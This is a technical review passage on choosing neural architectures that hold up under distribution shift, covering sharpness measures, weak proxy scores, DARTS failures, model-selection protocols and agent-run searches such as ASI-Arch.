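In the Small space of OoD-ViT-NAS, the ID accuracies of 1,000 designs span only 2.25 points. If a broad collection of models ranged from 40% to 82%, and this space covered the top 2.25 points, the spread in ID accuracy on the probit scale would shrink to about one fourteenth. A correlation of 0.95 between ID and shifted accuracy would then fall to 0.21. ID accuracy can therefore have a strong linear relationship with shifted accuracy across a broad collection of models, yet give only a mediocre ranking of the designs in this space.

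The formula assumes that the relation is linear, that the scatter is equally large at every level of ID accuracy, and that the narrower group differs from the full collection only in its range of ID accuracy. A search space doesn't quite meet the last assumption. Its designs resemble each other and may share a supernet, which could make the scatter smaller or larger than in a mixed collection.

### What range restriction leaves unexplained

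Range restriction can shrink a positive correlation towards zero but can't make it negative, so it doesn't explain the falling trends on Camelyon17 or the reversed groups of images.

The formula also fits NAS-Bench-201 less well than OoD-ViT-NAS. The benchmark's clean accuracies span a wide range because some of its designs contain no filters and do badly on any images. Yet Jung and colleagues described the clean ranking and the rankings on single corruptions as mostly uncorrelated at medium severity, while Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.990 for fog on the same CIFAR-10 images. One possible reason is that comparing rankings gives every pair of designs equal weight, and most pairs may come from a large group of similar designs. Another is that Miller and colleagues' models differed in much more than architecture. Plotting the recorded NAS-Bench-201 accuracies for fog on a probit scale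 would help settle this and require no training.

Finally, the formula takes the amount of scatter as an input, whatever its cause. No score computed from the architecture can predict scatter caused by random seeds. But if the scatter comes from the design, as the link with embedding dimension in OoD-ViT-NAS suggests, a better proxy score could predict some of it.

### Using ID accuracy in a search

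ID accuracy works well for ruling out poor candidates. With a correlation of 0.95 over the full range, a network one standard deviation below another in ID accuracy will be more accurate on shifted data less than 2% of the time. If the gap is only a twentieth of a standard deviation, this happens 46% of the time. If the roadside designer expects a shift like fog, she can safely drop the worst of her 400 classifiers, but she can learn almost nothing from the ID ranking of her best thirty.

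How much a better score could improve shifted accuracy depends on how far models scatter around the trend between ID and shifted accuracy. Suppose shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across the full collection, and thirty designs tie on ID accuracy. If R² is 0.99, the scatter is about 1 point, and the best of the thirty beats an average one by about 2 points. If the correlation is 0.95 (an R² of about 0.90), the scatter is 3.1 points and the expected gain is over 6 points. A score could capture only the part of these gains that isn't due to chance.

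Choosing the network with the highest ID accuracy can therefore lose little shifted accuracy, even when ID accuracy ranks the leading designs poorly. Miller and colleagues conjecture that on shifts such as ImageNet-V2, ordinary trained models stay within one percentage point of the line. If so, the network with the highest ID accuracy is at most two points less accurate under the shift than the best candidate. On Camelyon17, by contrast, two networks with the same 95% ID accuracy could differ by 45 points at the new hospital.

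## Whether flatter trained networks do better on shifted data

Training methods that seek flat minima often improve accuracy on shifted data. But flatness measured after training is a poor way to rank networks by that accuracy, even when they share one architecture. In some collections, the sharper networks do better under shift. An architecture search has to compare networks of different designs, which is even harder.

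### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

Sharpness is the rise in training loss $L$ when the weights $w$ change slightly. Average-case sharpness uses random changes $\delta$, and worst-case sharpness uses the most harmful change within a distance $\rho$:

$$S_{avg} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[L(w+\delta)\right] - L(w), \qquad S_{max} = \max_{|\delta|\le\rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w).$$

Near a minimum, small random noise in the weights raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the curvatures in all weight directions, while the worst change of the same size raises it in proportion to the largest curvature. Suppose one network has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0 in 999 others, and a second has a curvature of 1 in all 1,000. The first is ten times flatter under random noise, but the second is a hundred times flatter under the worst change. GeNAS and FlatNAS measure flatness under random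 noise, whereas SAM trains against the worst change.

### Rescaling the weights

Plain sharpness has the same scale problem as fixed-size weight noise, and the effect can be large. For example, a network with one hidden ReLU unit, which sets negative values to zero, outputs $v\max(0, ux)$. With $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, an input of 1 gives 6. Multiplying $u$ by 10 and dividing $v$ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input.

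If the correct output is 6 and the loss is the squared error, independent noise with standard deviation $s$ on both weights raises the loss by about $s^2(u^2+v^2)$. For $s = 0.1$, the increase is 0.13 with the original weights and 4.0 with the rescaled ones, so the same function looks about 31 times as sharp.

Making the noise proportional to each weight removes the problem. The average rise is then $(uv)^2(2s^2+s^4)$, which depends on the weights only through their product $uv$, so 5% noise raises the loss by an average of 0.18 in both versions. Sharpness measured this way is called adaptive. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that adaptive sharpness is also unchanged, or very nearly so, by the main rescalings possible in ResNets and vision transformers.

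### The scale of the outputs

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the size of the logits, the numbers a classifier computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, if the correct one's logit leads the other's by 2, the usual classification loss is 0.127. Multiplying the last layer's weights by five raises the lead to 10 and cuts the loss to 0.00005 without changing any predicted class. Random noise of 5% on the lead then raises the loss nearly 90 times less than before, so the rescaled network looks far flatter only because it is more confident.

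Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute sharpness after dividing each image's logits by their standard deviation across classes. FlatNAS avoids both scale problems by using proportional noise and counting errors. GeNAS adds fixed-size noise and measures the loss, so both problems can affect it.

### Vision transformers on ImageNet

Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether sharpness correlates strongly with test error and, if not, whether the flattest networks still do well. They measured adaptive sharpness on the training images without augmentation and computed its rank correlation with test error, Kendall's tau. A positive tau means flatter networks tend to make fewer errors.

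Their first collection contains 56 copies of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, trained from scratch on ImageNet. The copies differ in augmentation, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the random disabling of units or layers during training, and the learning rate of a final fine-tuning stage. Their test errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%. The models in the second collection started from weights trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of photographs. The third contains 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. All but one were fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings.

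| Networks | Sharpness | Noise size | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Average, normalised logits | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| From scratch | Average, raw logits | 0.05 | -0.55 | -0.40 | -0.42 | -0.57 |
| From scratch | Worst, normalised logits | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | -0.07 |
| From scratch | Worst, raw logits | 0.002 | -0.42 | -0.27 | -0.27 | -0.41 |
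| From ImageNet-21k | Average, normalised logits | 0.05 | -0.11 | -0.11 | -0.07 | -0.06 |
| From ImageNet-21k | Worst, normalised logits | 0.002 | -0.48 | -0.46 | -0.33 | -0.51 |
| From CLIP | Average, normalised logits | 0.001 | -0.03 | -0.36 | -0.34 | -0.33 |
| From CLIP | Average, normalised logits | 0.004 | -0.19 | 0.26 | -0.03 | 0.23 |
| From CLIP | Worst, raw logits | 0.002 | 0.20 | -0.51 | -0.18 | -0.58 |

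The top row is the best result for flatness, and its score, which uses average noise of about 5% and normalised logits, is close to what FlatNAS measures. On the three shifted sets, this score orders between 66% and 71% of pairs correctly. But tau is highest for ordinary ImageNet error, so the score may only reflect which networks are better in general. The score also fails in the second collection, where tau is about -0.1. With raw logits, tau changes sign, and the flattest of the 56 networks tend to be the worst.

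Worst-case sharpness with normalised logits mostly indicates how a network was trained. It separates the 56 networks into two clusters, those trained with units or layers randomly disabled and those trained without this, but the clusters don't differ clearly in error. Within each cluster, stronger weight decay is associated with lower error on shifted images, but sharpness doesn't reflect this.

### Fine-tuned CLIP and BERT models

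Among the CLIP networks, flatter ones usually do worse on shifted images. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace this to the learning rate. A high rate tends to produce flatter minima, but it also moves the network further from the features that made CLIP robust, which CLIP learned on a much larger dataset.

A search that trained every candidate from scratch with one learning rate would largely remove this cause, so the negative correlation might not appear there. But a designer who fine-tuned downloaded networks, each at its own best learning rate, could easily encounter it. She would also have to choose the noise size. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.004 changes tau on ImageNet-R from -0.36 to 0.26, and she can't tell which of the two values to use without shifted data.

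The experiment with BERT, a language model, keeps training settings the same across 50 copies fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All have similar accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but on one part of HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on superficial cues, accuracy ranges from 5% to 55% across the full pool of 100 copies. For worst-case sharpness, tau with error on three HANS tests lies between -0.24 and -0.07. Average-case sharpness predicts error no better, with tau between -0.58 and 0.24.

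### A controlled test on CIFAR-10

Flatness might have failed on these models because they are transformers, because the datasets are large, or because the networks stopped well short of zero training error. The last would matter because, away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness mostly measures the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. To test these explanations, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error.

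The experiments covered 12 definitions of sharpness at four noise sizes each. For the ResNets, tau between sharpness and error on CIFAR-10-C ranges from -0.62 to 0.24. For the transformers, it ranges from -0.63 to 0.08, and 47 of the 48 values are negative.

Sharpness predicted ordinary test error well among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, but not when the comparison included networks trained with different augmentation. The score closest to FlatNAS's, with 5% average noise and normalised logits, has a tau of 0.18 with clean error and 0.07 with corrupted error. This is discouraging because FlatNAS also used convolutional networks and CIFAR-10-C.

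### Why no single definition works

Andriushchenko and colleagues give a simple model in which the best definition of sharpness depends on the data. A linear predictor multiplies input feature $i$ by $\beta_i = u_i v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are trainable weights. With suitably scaled noise, average-case sharpness is proportional to $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, and worst-case sharpness is proportional to $\max_i|\beta_i|$.

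The predictor $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ is flatter on average than $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$, because its entries sum to 4 rather than 6. It is less flat in the worst case, because its largest entry is 4 rather than 1.5. A small sum is the better sign of low test loss if the true rule depends on a few features, and a small maximum is the better sign if the rule depends evenly on many. The designer would therefore need to know which kind of rule separates lorries from cars before she could choose a definition of flatness. Even with the right definition, tau with test loss was only about 0.8 across 200 such predictors, on data without any shift.

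### Sharpness next to source error

Even a weak score would be worth computing if it improved on predictions made from ID accuracy alone. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested this on about 12,000 networks in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained each network on some domains of PACS, VLCS (photographs from four collections) or rotated handwritten digits and tested it on another, choosing batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout at random.

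The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation, which compares rankings on a scale from -1 to 1, with error on the new domain. The last column combines each measure with error on held-out source images, using the same formula for all datasets.

| Measure | Alone | With source error |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.712 | |
| Uncertainty of predictions on source images | 0.598 | 0.712 |
| Path norm, a measure of weight size | 0.390 | 0.699 |
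| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 |
| Uncertainty of predictions on unlabelled target images | 0.734 | 0.777 |

Sharpness alone is a weak predictor of performance on shifted data, and adding it to source error does not improve the prediction. When Vedantam and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each environment, the correlation rose only to 0.713. They tested fewer definitions of sharpness than Andriushchenko and colleagues did, so another definition might have predicted performance slightly better.

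The Jacobian norm looks more useful, with a correlation of 0.420 alone and 0.762 in combination, but most of that comes from the rotated digits. On PACS and VLCS, its correlation alone is about zero. The best score in the table needs unlabelled images from the new domain, which the roadside designer doesn't have.

### Training for flatness

The evidence for flatness as a training goal is much better. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages a network's weights over every training step from when the validation loss stops improving until it has clearly risen. The averaged weights tend to lie near the middle of a flat region, whereas ordinary training often ends near its edge.

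On five datasets with unseen test domains, SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy, compared with a published baseline of 63.3%. When Cha and colleagues reran the baseline, partly with longer training, it reached 64.2%, so the fairer estimate of the gain is 2.7 points. SWAD also works without domain labels. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, but it raised ImageNet-R accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered mean corruption error from 57.6% to 55.7%.

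Better ID accuracy doesn't explain all of SWAD's gain. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, nearly matched SWAD's ID accuracy on PACS (97.6% against 97.7%), but its accuracy on unseen styles was 83.8%, below both SWAD (87.1%) and ordinary training (85.3%). Across the four methods whose flatness Cha and colleagues compared, accuracy on unseen styles rose with flatness, as expected. From sharpest to flattest, the methods were ordinary training (85.3%), SAM (85.5%), an older form of weight averaging (85.9%) and SWAD (87.1%).

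Some results fit the flatness explanation less well. The SAM gain on PACS was not statistically significant, and combining SAM with SWAD gave 65.5% over the five datasets, worse than SWAD alone. Cha and colleagues suspect that SAM makes the weights along the training path too similar for averaging to help much. If so, SWAD benefits from combining varied solutions, as an ensemble does, as well as from flatness. Their supporting bound, like the one by Zou and colleagues, contains a distance to the target distribution that the designer can't compute.

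*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) compares SAM and seven variants with Adam, a standard optimiser, on four small datasets.

| Training method | Rotated digits | Brightened digits | Forest type | Portraits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 25.3% | 85.0% | 69.8% | 86.4% | 66.6% |
| SAM | 26.1% | 93.9% | 72.3% | 87.8% | 70.0% |
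| SAM on normalisation layers only | 24.8% | 95.3% | 72.5% | 87.7% | 70.1% |
| Best variant for each dataset | 27.2% | 96.5% | 73.6% | 90.8% | 72.0% |

The paper reports relative gains of 4.76% for SAM and 8.01% for the best variants, equal to 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points. About two-thirds of the SAM gain comes from the brightened digits, where the shift adds a constant to every pixel. The last row also overstates the gain to expect without shifted data, because it uses the variant with the highest shifted accuracy on each dataset.

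Adam alone used a learning rate of 0.001, while SAM used Adam at 0.01. A higher learning rate often gives flatter minima on its own, so some of the gain may come from the learning rate rather than SAM. The third row also fits poorly with the usual explanation, because applying SAM only to the normalisation layers, which hold a small share of a network's weights, worked as well on average as applying it to all the weights. Schapiro and Zhao also cite earlier work which found that low sharpness does not account for all of SAM's benefits.

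### Why training can help when ranking fails

Suppose design A has a sharpness of 10 and 30% error in fog after ordinary training, and design B has a sharpness of 3 and 34% error. Training with SAM instead gives A a sharpness of 4 and 27% error, and B a sharpness of 1 and 31% error. Training for flatness lowers each design's error in fog by three percentage points. But B is flatter than A with either training method, so choosing the flatter design would give worse results in fog.

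The ResNets on CIFAR-10 show a milder version of this, where the correlation is good within each augmentation group but poor across groups. In the FlatNAS experiments on CIFAR-10, SAM almost closed the gap between two designs in noise tolerance but not in corruption error.

*From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that SAM improved detection on several unseen test sets, and that sharpness correlated significantly with error on five of six sets from other domains. However, the SAM-trained detectors were generally flatter than the Adam-trained ones. If they were also more accurate, much of the correlation could come from the difference between SAM and Adam. Checking the correlation among detectors trained the same way would help separate the claim that sharpness predicts error from the claim that SAM improves detection.

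Other recent work gives less support to measured flatness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds that weight decay, data augmentation and SAM all change which minimum a network reaches, and that weight decay sometimes leads to a sharper minimum without making the network more reliable. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new definition of sharpness, partly because many studies had found that existing definitions correlate poorly with generalisation.

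### Comparing different architectures

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture, and Vedantam and colleagues also left the effect of architecture unstudied. An architecture search, however, must compare networks with different architectures. The usual argument for flat minima assumes one loss surface that moves slightly when the data change, so that a network in a wide valley keeps a low loss. Changing the width or depth creates a different surface, and the argument then doesn't predict which network should do better. Sharpness failed the easier test within one architecture, but that doesn't prove it will fail across architectures. Designs may differ in sharpness for reasons that affect robustness, though they can also differ for reasons that don't.

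In the one-unit network from before, replacing the hidden unit with four copies, each with a quarter of the outgoing weight, doesn't change the function. The wider network would make the same mistakes in fog, but proportional noise of 5% raises its loss by 0.045 instead of 0.18, because independent errors in the four copies partly cancel. Adding a layer with a weight of 1 to the original network also leaves the function unchanged, but the same noise then raises the loss by 0.27. Measuring flatness with average noise therefore makes wide networks look flatter and deep ones sharper, even when they behave identically.

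A worst-case score that lets every weight change by up to 5% corrects for width but not for depth. The largest possible output is $6 \times 1.05^2 \approx 6.6$ for both the one-unit and the four-unit network, but $6 \times 1.05^3 \approx 6.9$ for the network with the extra layer.

Combining sharpness with a second measure might correct for such differences. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) studies sharpness paired with various measures of complexity, such as the size of the weights, without fixing a formula for combining them. It covers ordinary generalisation, so it doesn't show whether such pairs can rank architectures under shift.

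A noise score could look successful in OoD-ViT-NAS merely because it favours wide, shallow networks, since embedding dimension mattered most there. Comparing only designs of equal width and depth would show whether the score measures anything else.

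## How selection on a stand-in score goes wrong

Choosing the best of 1,000 architectures with a weak proxy score can raise accuracy on shifted data by about one percentage point, roughly half of what a perfect score would gain. But this holds only if the score works as well for the top-scoring designs as for ordinary ones. Published searches have returned designs that scored well and then performed badly. Some methods also look better than they should because researchers chose the settings after seeing results on shifted data.

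### What a weak score gains

Suppose that a proxy score and shifted accuracy are jointly normal across a search space, with correlation $r$, and that shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of $s$ points. A design whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average then has an expected accuracy $rsz$ points above average. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent standard normal numbers, choosing the top-scoring design out of $N$ gains on average

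$$\text{gain} = r\,s\,m_N, \qquad r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2}\right).$$

The second formula converts Kendall's tau into a correlation. On vision transformers, parameter count had the best average tau with shifted accuracy, 0.36, which gives an $r$ of about 0.54. The shifted accuracies of 1,000 designs spanned 3.80 points on average. Since 1,000 draws from a normal distribution typically span about 6.5 standard deviations, the standard deviation $s$ is about 0.6 points. With $m_{1000} = 3.24$, the gain from selecting by parameter count is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.9 for a score that always finds the best design.

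Examining 10,000 designs instead of 1,000 raises the gain only slightly, to 1.24 points. Raising tau from 0.36 to 0.45, still with 1,000 designs, would raise the gain slightly more.

These gains are relative to an average design, but the designer of the roadside camera would otherwise pick by ID accuracy. If ID accuracy had a tau of 0.30, picking by it would already gain 0.88 points, and switching to the better score would add only 0.16 points.

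### When more search makes the result worse

The calculation fails if a few designs get high scores for the wrong reason. Suppose 1% of designs outscore all the others but are two points less accurate than average on shifted data, while the score behaves as before on the remaining 99%.

| Designs examined | Average gain, jointly normal | Average gain, with 1% flawed designs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 points | 0.26 points |
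| 100 | 0.81 points | -0.97 points |
| 1,000 | 1.04 points | -2.00 points |

A search of ten designs usually includes no flawed ones, but a search of 1,000 almost always returns one. The flawed designs only lower tau over the whole space from 0.36 to 0.33, because few pairs include one. A researcher who validated the score on 50 random designs would have a 60% chance of drawing no flawed ones.

A milder failure occurs when a score only separates good groups of designs from bad ones, as may happen with embedding dimension. Once a search reliably picks from the good group, examining more candidates does not improve the choice.

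### Searches that selected noise

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) let DARTS choose, for each connection, between a 3×3 convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. The noise operation can only do harm, but DARTS selected it for five of eight operations.

They added this operation to expose the problem, but DARTS also produced poor designs in three more natural search spaces. There it mostly chose skip connections, which pass data on unchanged and have no weights. *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) reports that a deeper search network made this worse, and in some cases all 16 operations were skip connections.

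In all four spaces, the search network's validation error converged normally even as the selected designs got worse. Zela and colleagues retrained the selected designs from scratch every few epochs and found that the test error of these retrained networks began to rise partway through the search.

Zela and colleagues studied this more closely in a space of only 81 designs, all of which they had evaluated beforehand. DARTS found a design close to the best one, but from around epoch 40 its choices got worse while its validation error stayed low. A random search with shared weights ended with a better design. They conclude that the architecture parameters had overfitted the validation set.

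The final step of DARTS, which removes most of the operations from the mixture evaluated during the search, may also be to blame. If the loss changes sharply as the mixture changes, removing operations can greatly reduce accuracy. Zela and colleagues found that designs whose loss had low curvature in the architecture parameters never lost much accuracy at this step. Testing the search network on fresh ID images before the removal would help separate this explanation from overfitting to the validation images, because only overfitting should raise the network's error there.

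Across 24 designs in one space, the largest curvature had a correlation of 0.867 with test error. This led to a stopping rule that needs no test data. The search stops when the curvature, averaged over neighbouring epochs, has risen by more than a third in five epochs, and it returns the design from before the rise. The table shows test error on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Choices on each connection | DARTS | DARTS with early stopping |
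|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| Convolution or skip | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| Convolution, skip or zero | 4.12% | 3.71% |
| Convolution or noise | 6.95% | 4.17% |

Curvature is not a reliable warning sign for every search method. *DARTS-* (2020) adds an auxiliary connection to DARTS and finds good designs even though the curvature usually grows. In one comparison, its design reached 97.58% accuracy and the DARTS design 94.84%, but their curvatures were similarly high (0.42 and 0.52), so a rule based on curvature could have rejected the better design.

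Validation overfitting can also happen without any of these problems, because a search compares many noisy measurements. If the designer validates on 5,000 photographs, the measured accuracy of a 94% network has a standard error of 0.34 points. Among 1,000 equally good designs with independent errors, the winner would look 1.1 points better than it is. Networks tend to misclassify the same photographs, so the real inflation is smaller than this. But her best thirty classifiers are all within one point of each other, so even a fraction of that inflation could determine which one she picks.

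### Cheap rankings that do not survive full training

The DARTS results show how scores from a search network can fail to predict how well designs perform when they are later trained separately. Training smaller copies of each design avoids shared weights, but the designs can still rank differently at full size.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) trained four language-model designs at two sizes. All four use linear attention, which stores the preceding text in a fixed-size memory. One of them, CFDN, came from the team's own search. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of common-sense questions.

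| Design | 150 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GDN2 | 43.60% | 52.65% |
| CFDN | 43.29% | 54.53% |
| GDN | 42.88% | 53.73% |
| KDA | 41.94% | 53.90% |

GDN2 is the best of the four designs at the small size and the worst at the large one. Tau between the two rankings is -0.33. With only four designs, and differences of at most two points, the disagreement between the rankings could be partly chance. Still, someone who had chosen by common-sense accuracy at the small size would have picked the wrong design.

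### A score that mostly tracks size

A score can correlate well with shifted accuracy and be no use for choosing among designs of the same size. Let $r_{sy}$ be the correlation between score and shifted accuracy, $r_{sp}$ the correlation between score and parameter count, and $r_{py}$ the correlation between parameter count and shifted accuracy. Among designs of equal size, and again assuming normality, the correlation between score and shifted accuracy is

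$$\frac{r_{sy} - r_{sp}\,r_{py}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sp}^2)(1-r_{py}^2)}}.$$

If the three correlations are 0.50, 0.90 and 0.54, the result is only 0.04. Choosing the best of 1,000 designs by this score gains almost one point when size varies freely, but about 0.06 points when size is fixed.

This may be true of DSS, which ranked vision transformers slightly less well than parameter count did. But nobody has computed its tau among models with the same parameter count.

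Search designers can guard against this. Liu and colleagues keep depth and overall width the same for all candidates and train designs that need more computation on less text. FlatNAS's penalty on parameter count is a weaker safeguard, because it limits network size but doesn't make it equal across candidates.

### Choosing by source, held-out or target data

The way models are selected can change which training method looks best. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this with DomainBed, a testbed for methods that learn from several labelled source domains and are tested on an unseen one. The study compared nine training methods on seven datasets. For each method and test domain, it tried 20 random combinations of settings such as learning rate. The whole study was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks.

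They then chose among the 20 combinations in three ways:

- **Source validation** uses held-back images from the same domains as the training images.
- **Held-out domain** leaves out one source domain at a time, tests on it, and averages the results. The chosen settings are then used to train on all the source domains.
- **Target data** uses labelled images from the test domain, which a designer without shifted data would not have.

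The table shows average accuracy on the unseen domains, with each method's rank among the nine.

| Training method | Source validation | Held-out domain | Target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% (3rd) | 63.8% (4th) | 68.9% (6th) |
| CORAL | 67.2% (1st) | 63.9% (3rd) | 69.1% (joint 3rd) |
| MMD | 66.8% (joint 4th) | 64.7% (1st) | 69.4% (1st) |
| IRM | 66.0% (8th) | 62.9% (6th) | 69.2% (2nd) |

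CORAL and MMD make the features of different domains statistically similar. IRM looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every source domain. IRM moves from eighth place under source validation to second when models are selected using target data. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation (tau) between the two rankings is only about 0.2. However, the methods perform so similarly that small differences can move them several places.

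Most of the change comes from Colored MNIST, where colour is a spurious feature. When target data is used for selection, IRM scores 70.2% on this dataset and ordinary training scores 58.5%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM would rank last of the nine methods instead of second. The dataset also accounts for about four fifths of the drop in ordinary training's accuracy when selection uses a held-out domain instead of source validation.

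For the roadside camera, the most relevant dataset is Terra Incognita, which contains photographs from wildlife cameras at different locations. Ordinary training reaches 47.2% accuracy when settings are chosen with source validation, 46.2% with a held-out domain and 52.7% with target data. Using labelled photographs from the new location only to choose settings therefore adds 5.5 points over source validation. This may understate their value, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used target data to choose among the 20 final networks but not to decide when to stop training.

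Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. The same applies to an architecture search, although their DomainBed experiments varied training methods and settings, not architectures. Choosing models by source validation accuracy is also easier on datasets where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together, which Salaudeen and colleagues found to be true of most leading test sets.

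### Why a held-out domain might still be better

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue for the opposite choice. They assume that source and target domains are random draws from one population of domains, and bound the average error on a new domain. With $n$ source domains and $m$ examples from each, the bound holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$:

$$L \le \hat{L} + 2R_{mn} + 2R_n + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

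$L$ is the expected loss on a new domain and $\hat{L}$ is the training loss. The complexity $R_k$ measures how well models of the given type can fit random labels on $k$ examples. A bound for a single distribution would have only one complexity term. The extra term, $R_n$, depends on the number of domains, not the number of photographs, so Li and colleagues expect simpler models to do best on new domains.

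The bound itself doesn't help the roadside designer. With one site and 95% confidence, its last term alone is 4.4, more than the maximum possible loss of 1. She would need photographs from nearly 2,000 sites to reduce that term to 0.1.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained linear classifiers on fixed features, mostly from vision transformers, so that a single setting controlled the classifier's complexity and they could test its whole range. Choosing that setting with held-out domains gave higher accuracy than source validation in 8 of 11 comparisons, and accuracy was at most 0.2 points lower in the other three. The largest gain was on the wildlife camera data, from 38.8% to 45.4%. In all 11 comparisons, selection with held-out domains produced a simpler classifier than source validation did.

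Li and colleagues call this result decisive and attribute DomainBed's opposite finding to noisy tuning, since 20 random trials are few for a neural network with many settings. That is plausible, but they also did not test Colored MNIST, which caused most of the loss in DomainBed. On DomainBed's other six datasets, source validation beats a held-out domain by only 0.8 points for ordinary training. The disagreement is smaller than the headline averages suggest, though the two studies still have opposite results on PACS.

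A larger network can still fit the advice to prefer simpler models, because complexity in the bound depends on the size of the weights and how training restricts them, as well as on the network's design. Larger transformers tended to do better under shift, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 because larger networks of that family generalise better.

The roadside designer has only one site, so she can't hold out a whole site. She could instead hold out a month, a time of day or a direction of travel. These groups differ less than two sites would, but a design that fails on evening photographs after training on morning ones is a poor candidate for a new timetable.

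### How shifted results leak into a method

FlatNAS searches with clean images only, but Gambella and colleagues preferred $\alpha = 0.5$ to 0.1 and 0.9 because it gave the lowest error on corrupted images.

Without those results, a designer might have chosen 0.9, the value with the lowest clean error on both datasets. FlatNAS's lead over the CNAS network retrained with SAM would then shrink from 4.9 points to 1.3 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a two-point lead would become a deficit of 0.9 points.

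The result would have held under a rule of choosing the networks with the lowest $R$. The networks found with $\alpha = 0.5$ also have the lowest $R$ on both datasets, and computing $R$ requires only training images. But a suitable rule is easy to find once the results are known, so this one would count as evidence only if Gambella and colleagues had committed to it before testing on corrupted images.

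Picking the best of even three values of $\alpha$ can make a method look better than it is. If $\alpha$ had no effect and repeated searches varied by a standard deviation of two points in corruption error, the best of three would still look 1.7 points better than a typical search on average. G-NAS compared seven weights on its shifted test sets, so chance could inflate its result more.

By contrast, Gambella and colleagues used a noise level of 5% throughout, citing earlier work in which a single level already correlated well with generalisation. A designer could make that choice without shifted data.

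A cleaner experiment would go as follows.

1. Before testing on any shifted images, write down the search space, the score and all its settings, the number of candidates and the rule for picking the final network. Name the baselines too, including the most accurate design on ID data and a random design of the same size.
2. If a setting needs tuning on shifted data, tune it on one family of shifts, such as noise and blur, and say so. The search then no longer uses only ID data.
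3. Repeat the search with several seeds, and retrain every selected design and baseline with the same recipe.
4. Test once on a different family, such as photographs from new places or sketches, and report every result.

The shifts used for tuning and for reporting results need to come from clearly different families, because tuning on Gaussian blur and reporting on motion blur would still reward a method for handling blur. Researchers can also swap the two families and repeat the experiment to check whether the preferred settings depend on the shift used for tuning.

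Limiting access to the test data also helps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method 20 queries of that data, one per combination of settings, and suggested adding random noise to the reported accuracies as a possible alternative.

### What agent-run searches select on

In some recent searches, language-model agents invent designs, write the code and run the experiments. This removes the fixed search space, but the agents still need a score to compare the designs.

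ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention. It scores each design by

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\left[S(\Delta_{loss}) + S(\Delta_{benchmark}) + J\right].$$

The two differences measure improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, in loss and in benchmark results. $S$ is an S-shaped function that flattens large improvements, and $J$ is a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance. Benchmark questions don't come from the same distribution as the training text, so this search doesn't use ID data alone.

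After about 900 experiments, further improvements in loss and benchmarks hardly raised the fitness, so the language model's rating, which kept rising, had more influence. Xu and colleagues intended this and take the rising rating as a sign of more principled designs, but a search can also get better at producing whatever the model happens to rate highly.

To catch some forms of cheating, ASI-Arch discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below the baseline, because the network probably has access to the words it should predict. A later test changes the end of a text and checks that the network's processing of the beginning stays the same.

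Xu and colleagues tested their five finalists on six benchmarks that the search had not used. The finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search and 0.29 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains are not due to overfitting. The smaller gain could still reflect some overfitting, or the new benchmarks may be less sensitive to design. Mamba2, a human-designed architecture that this search did not select, scored 0.71 points above DeltaNet on the old benchmarks and 0.13 below it on the new ones, which favours the second explanation. Xu and colleagues call the new benchmarks out-of-distribution, but they are new tasks, such as reading comprehension and science questions, not damaged versions of familiar inputs.

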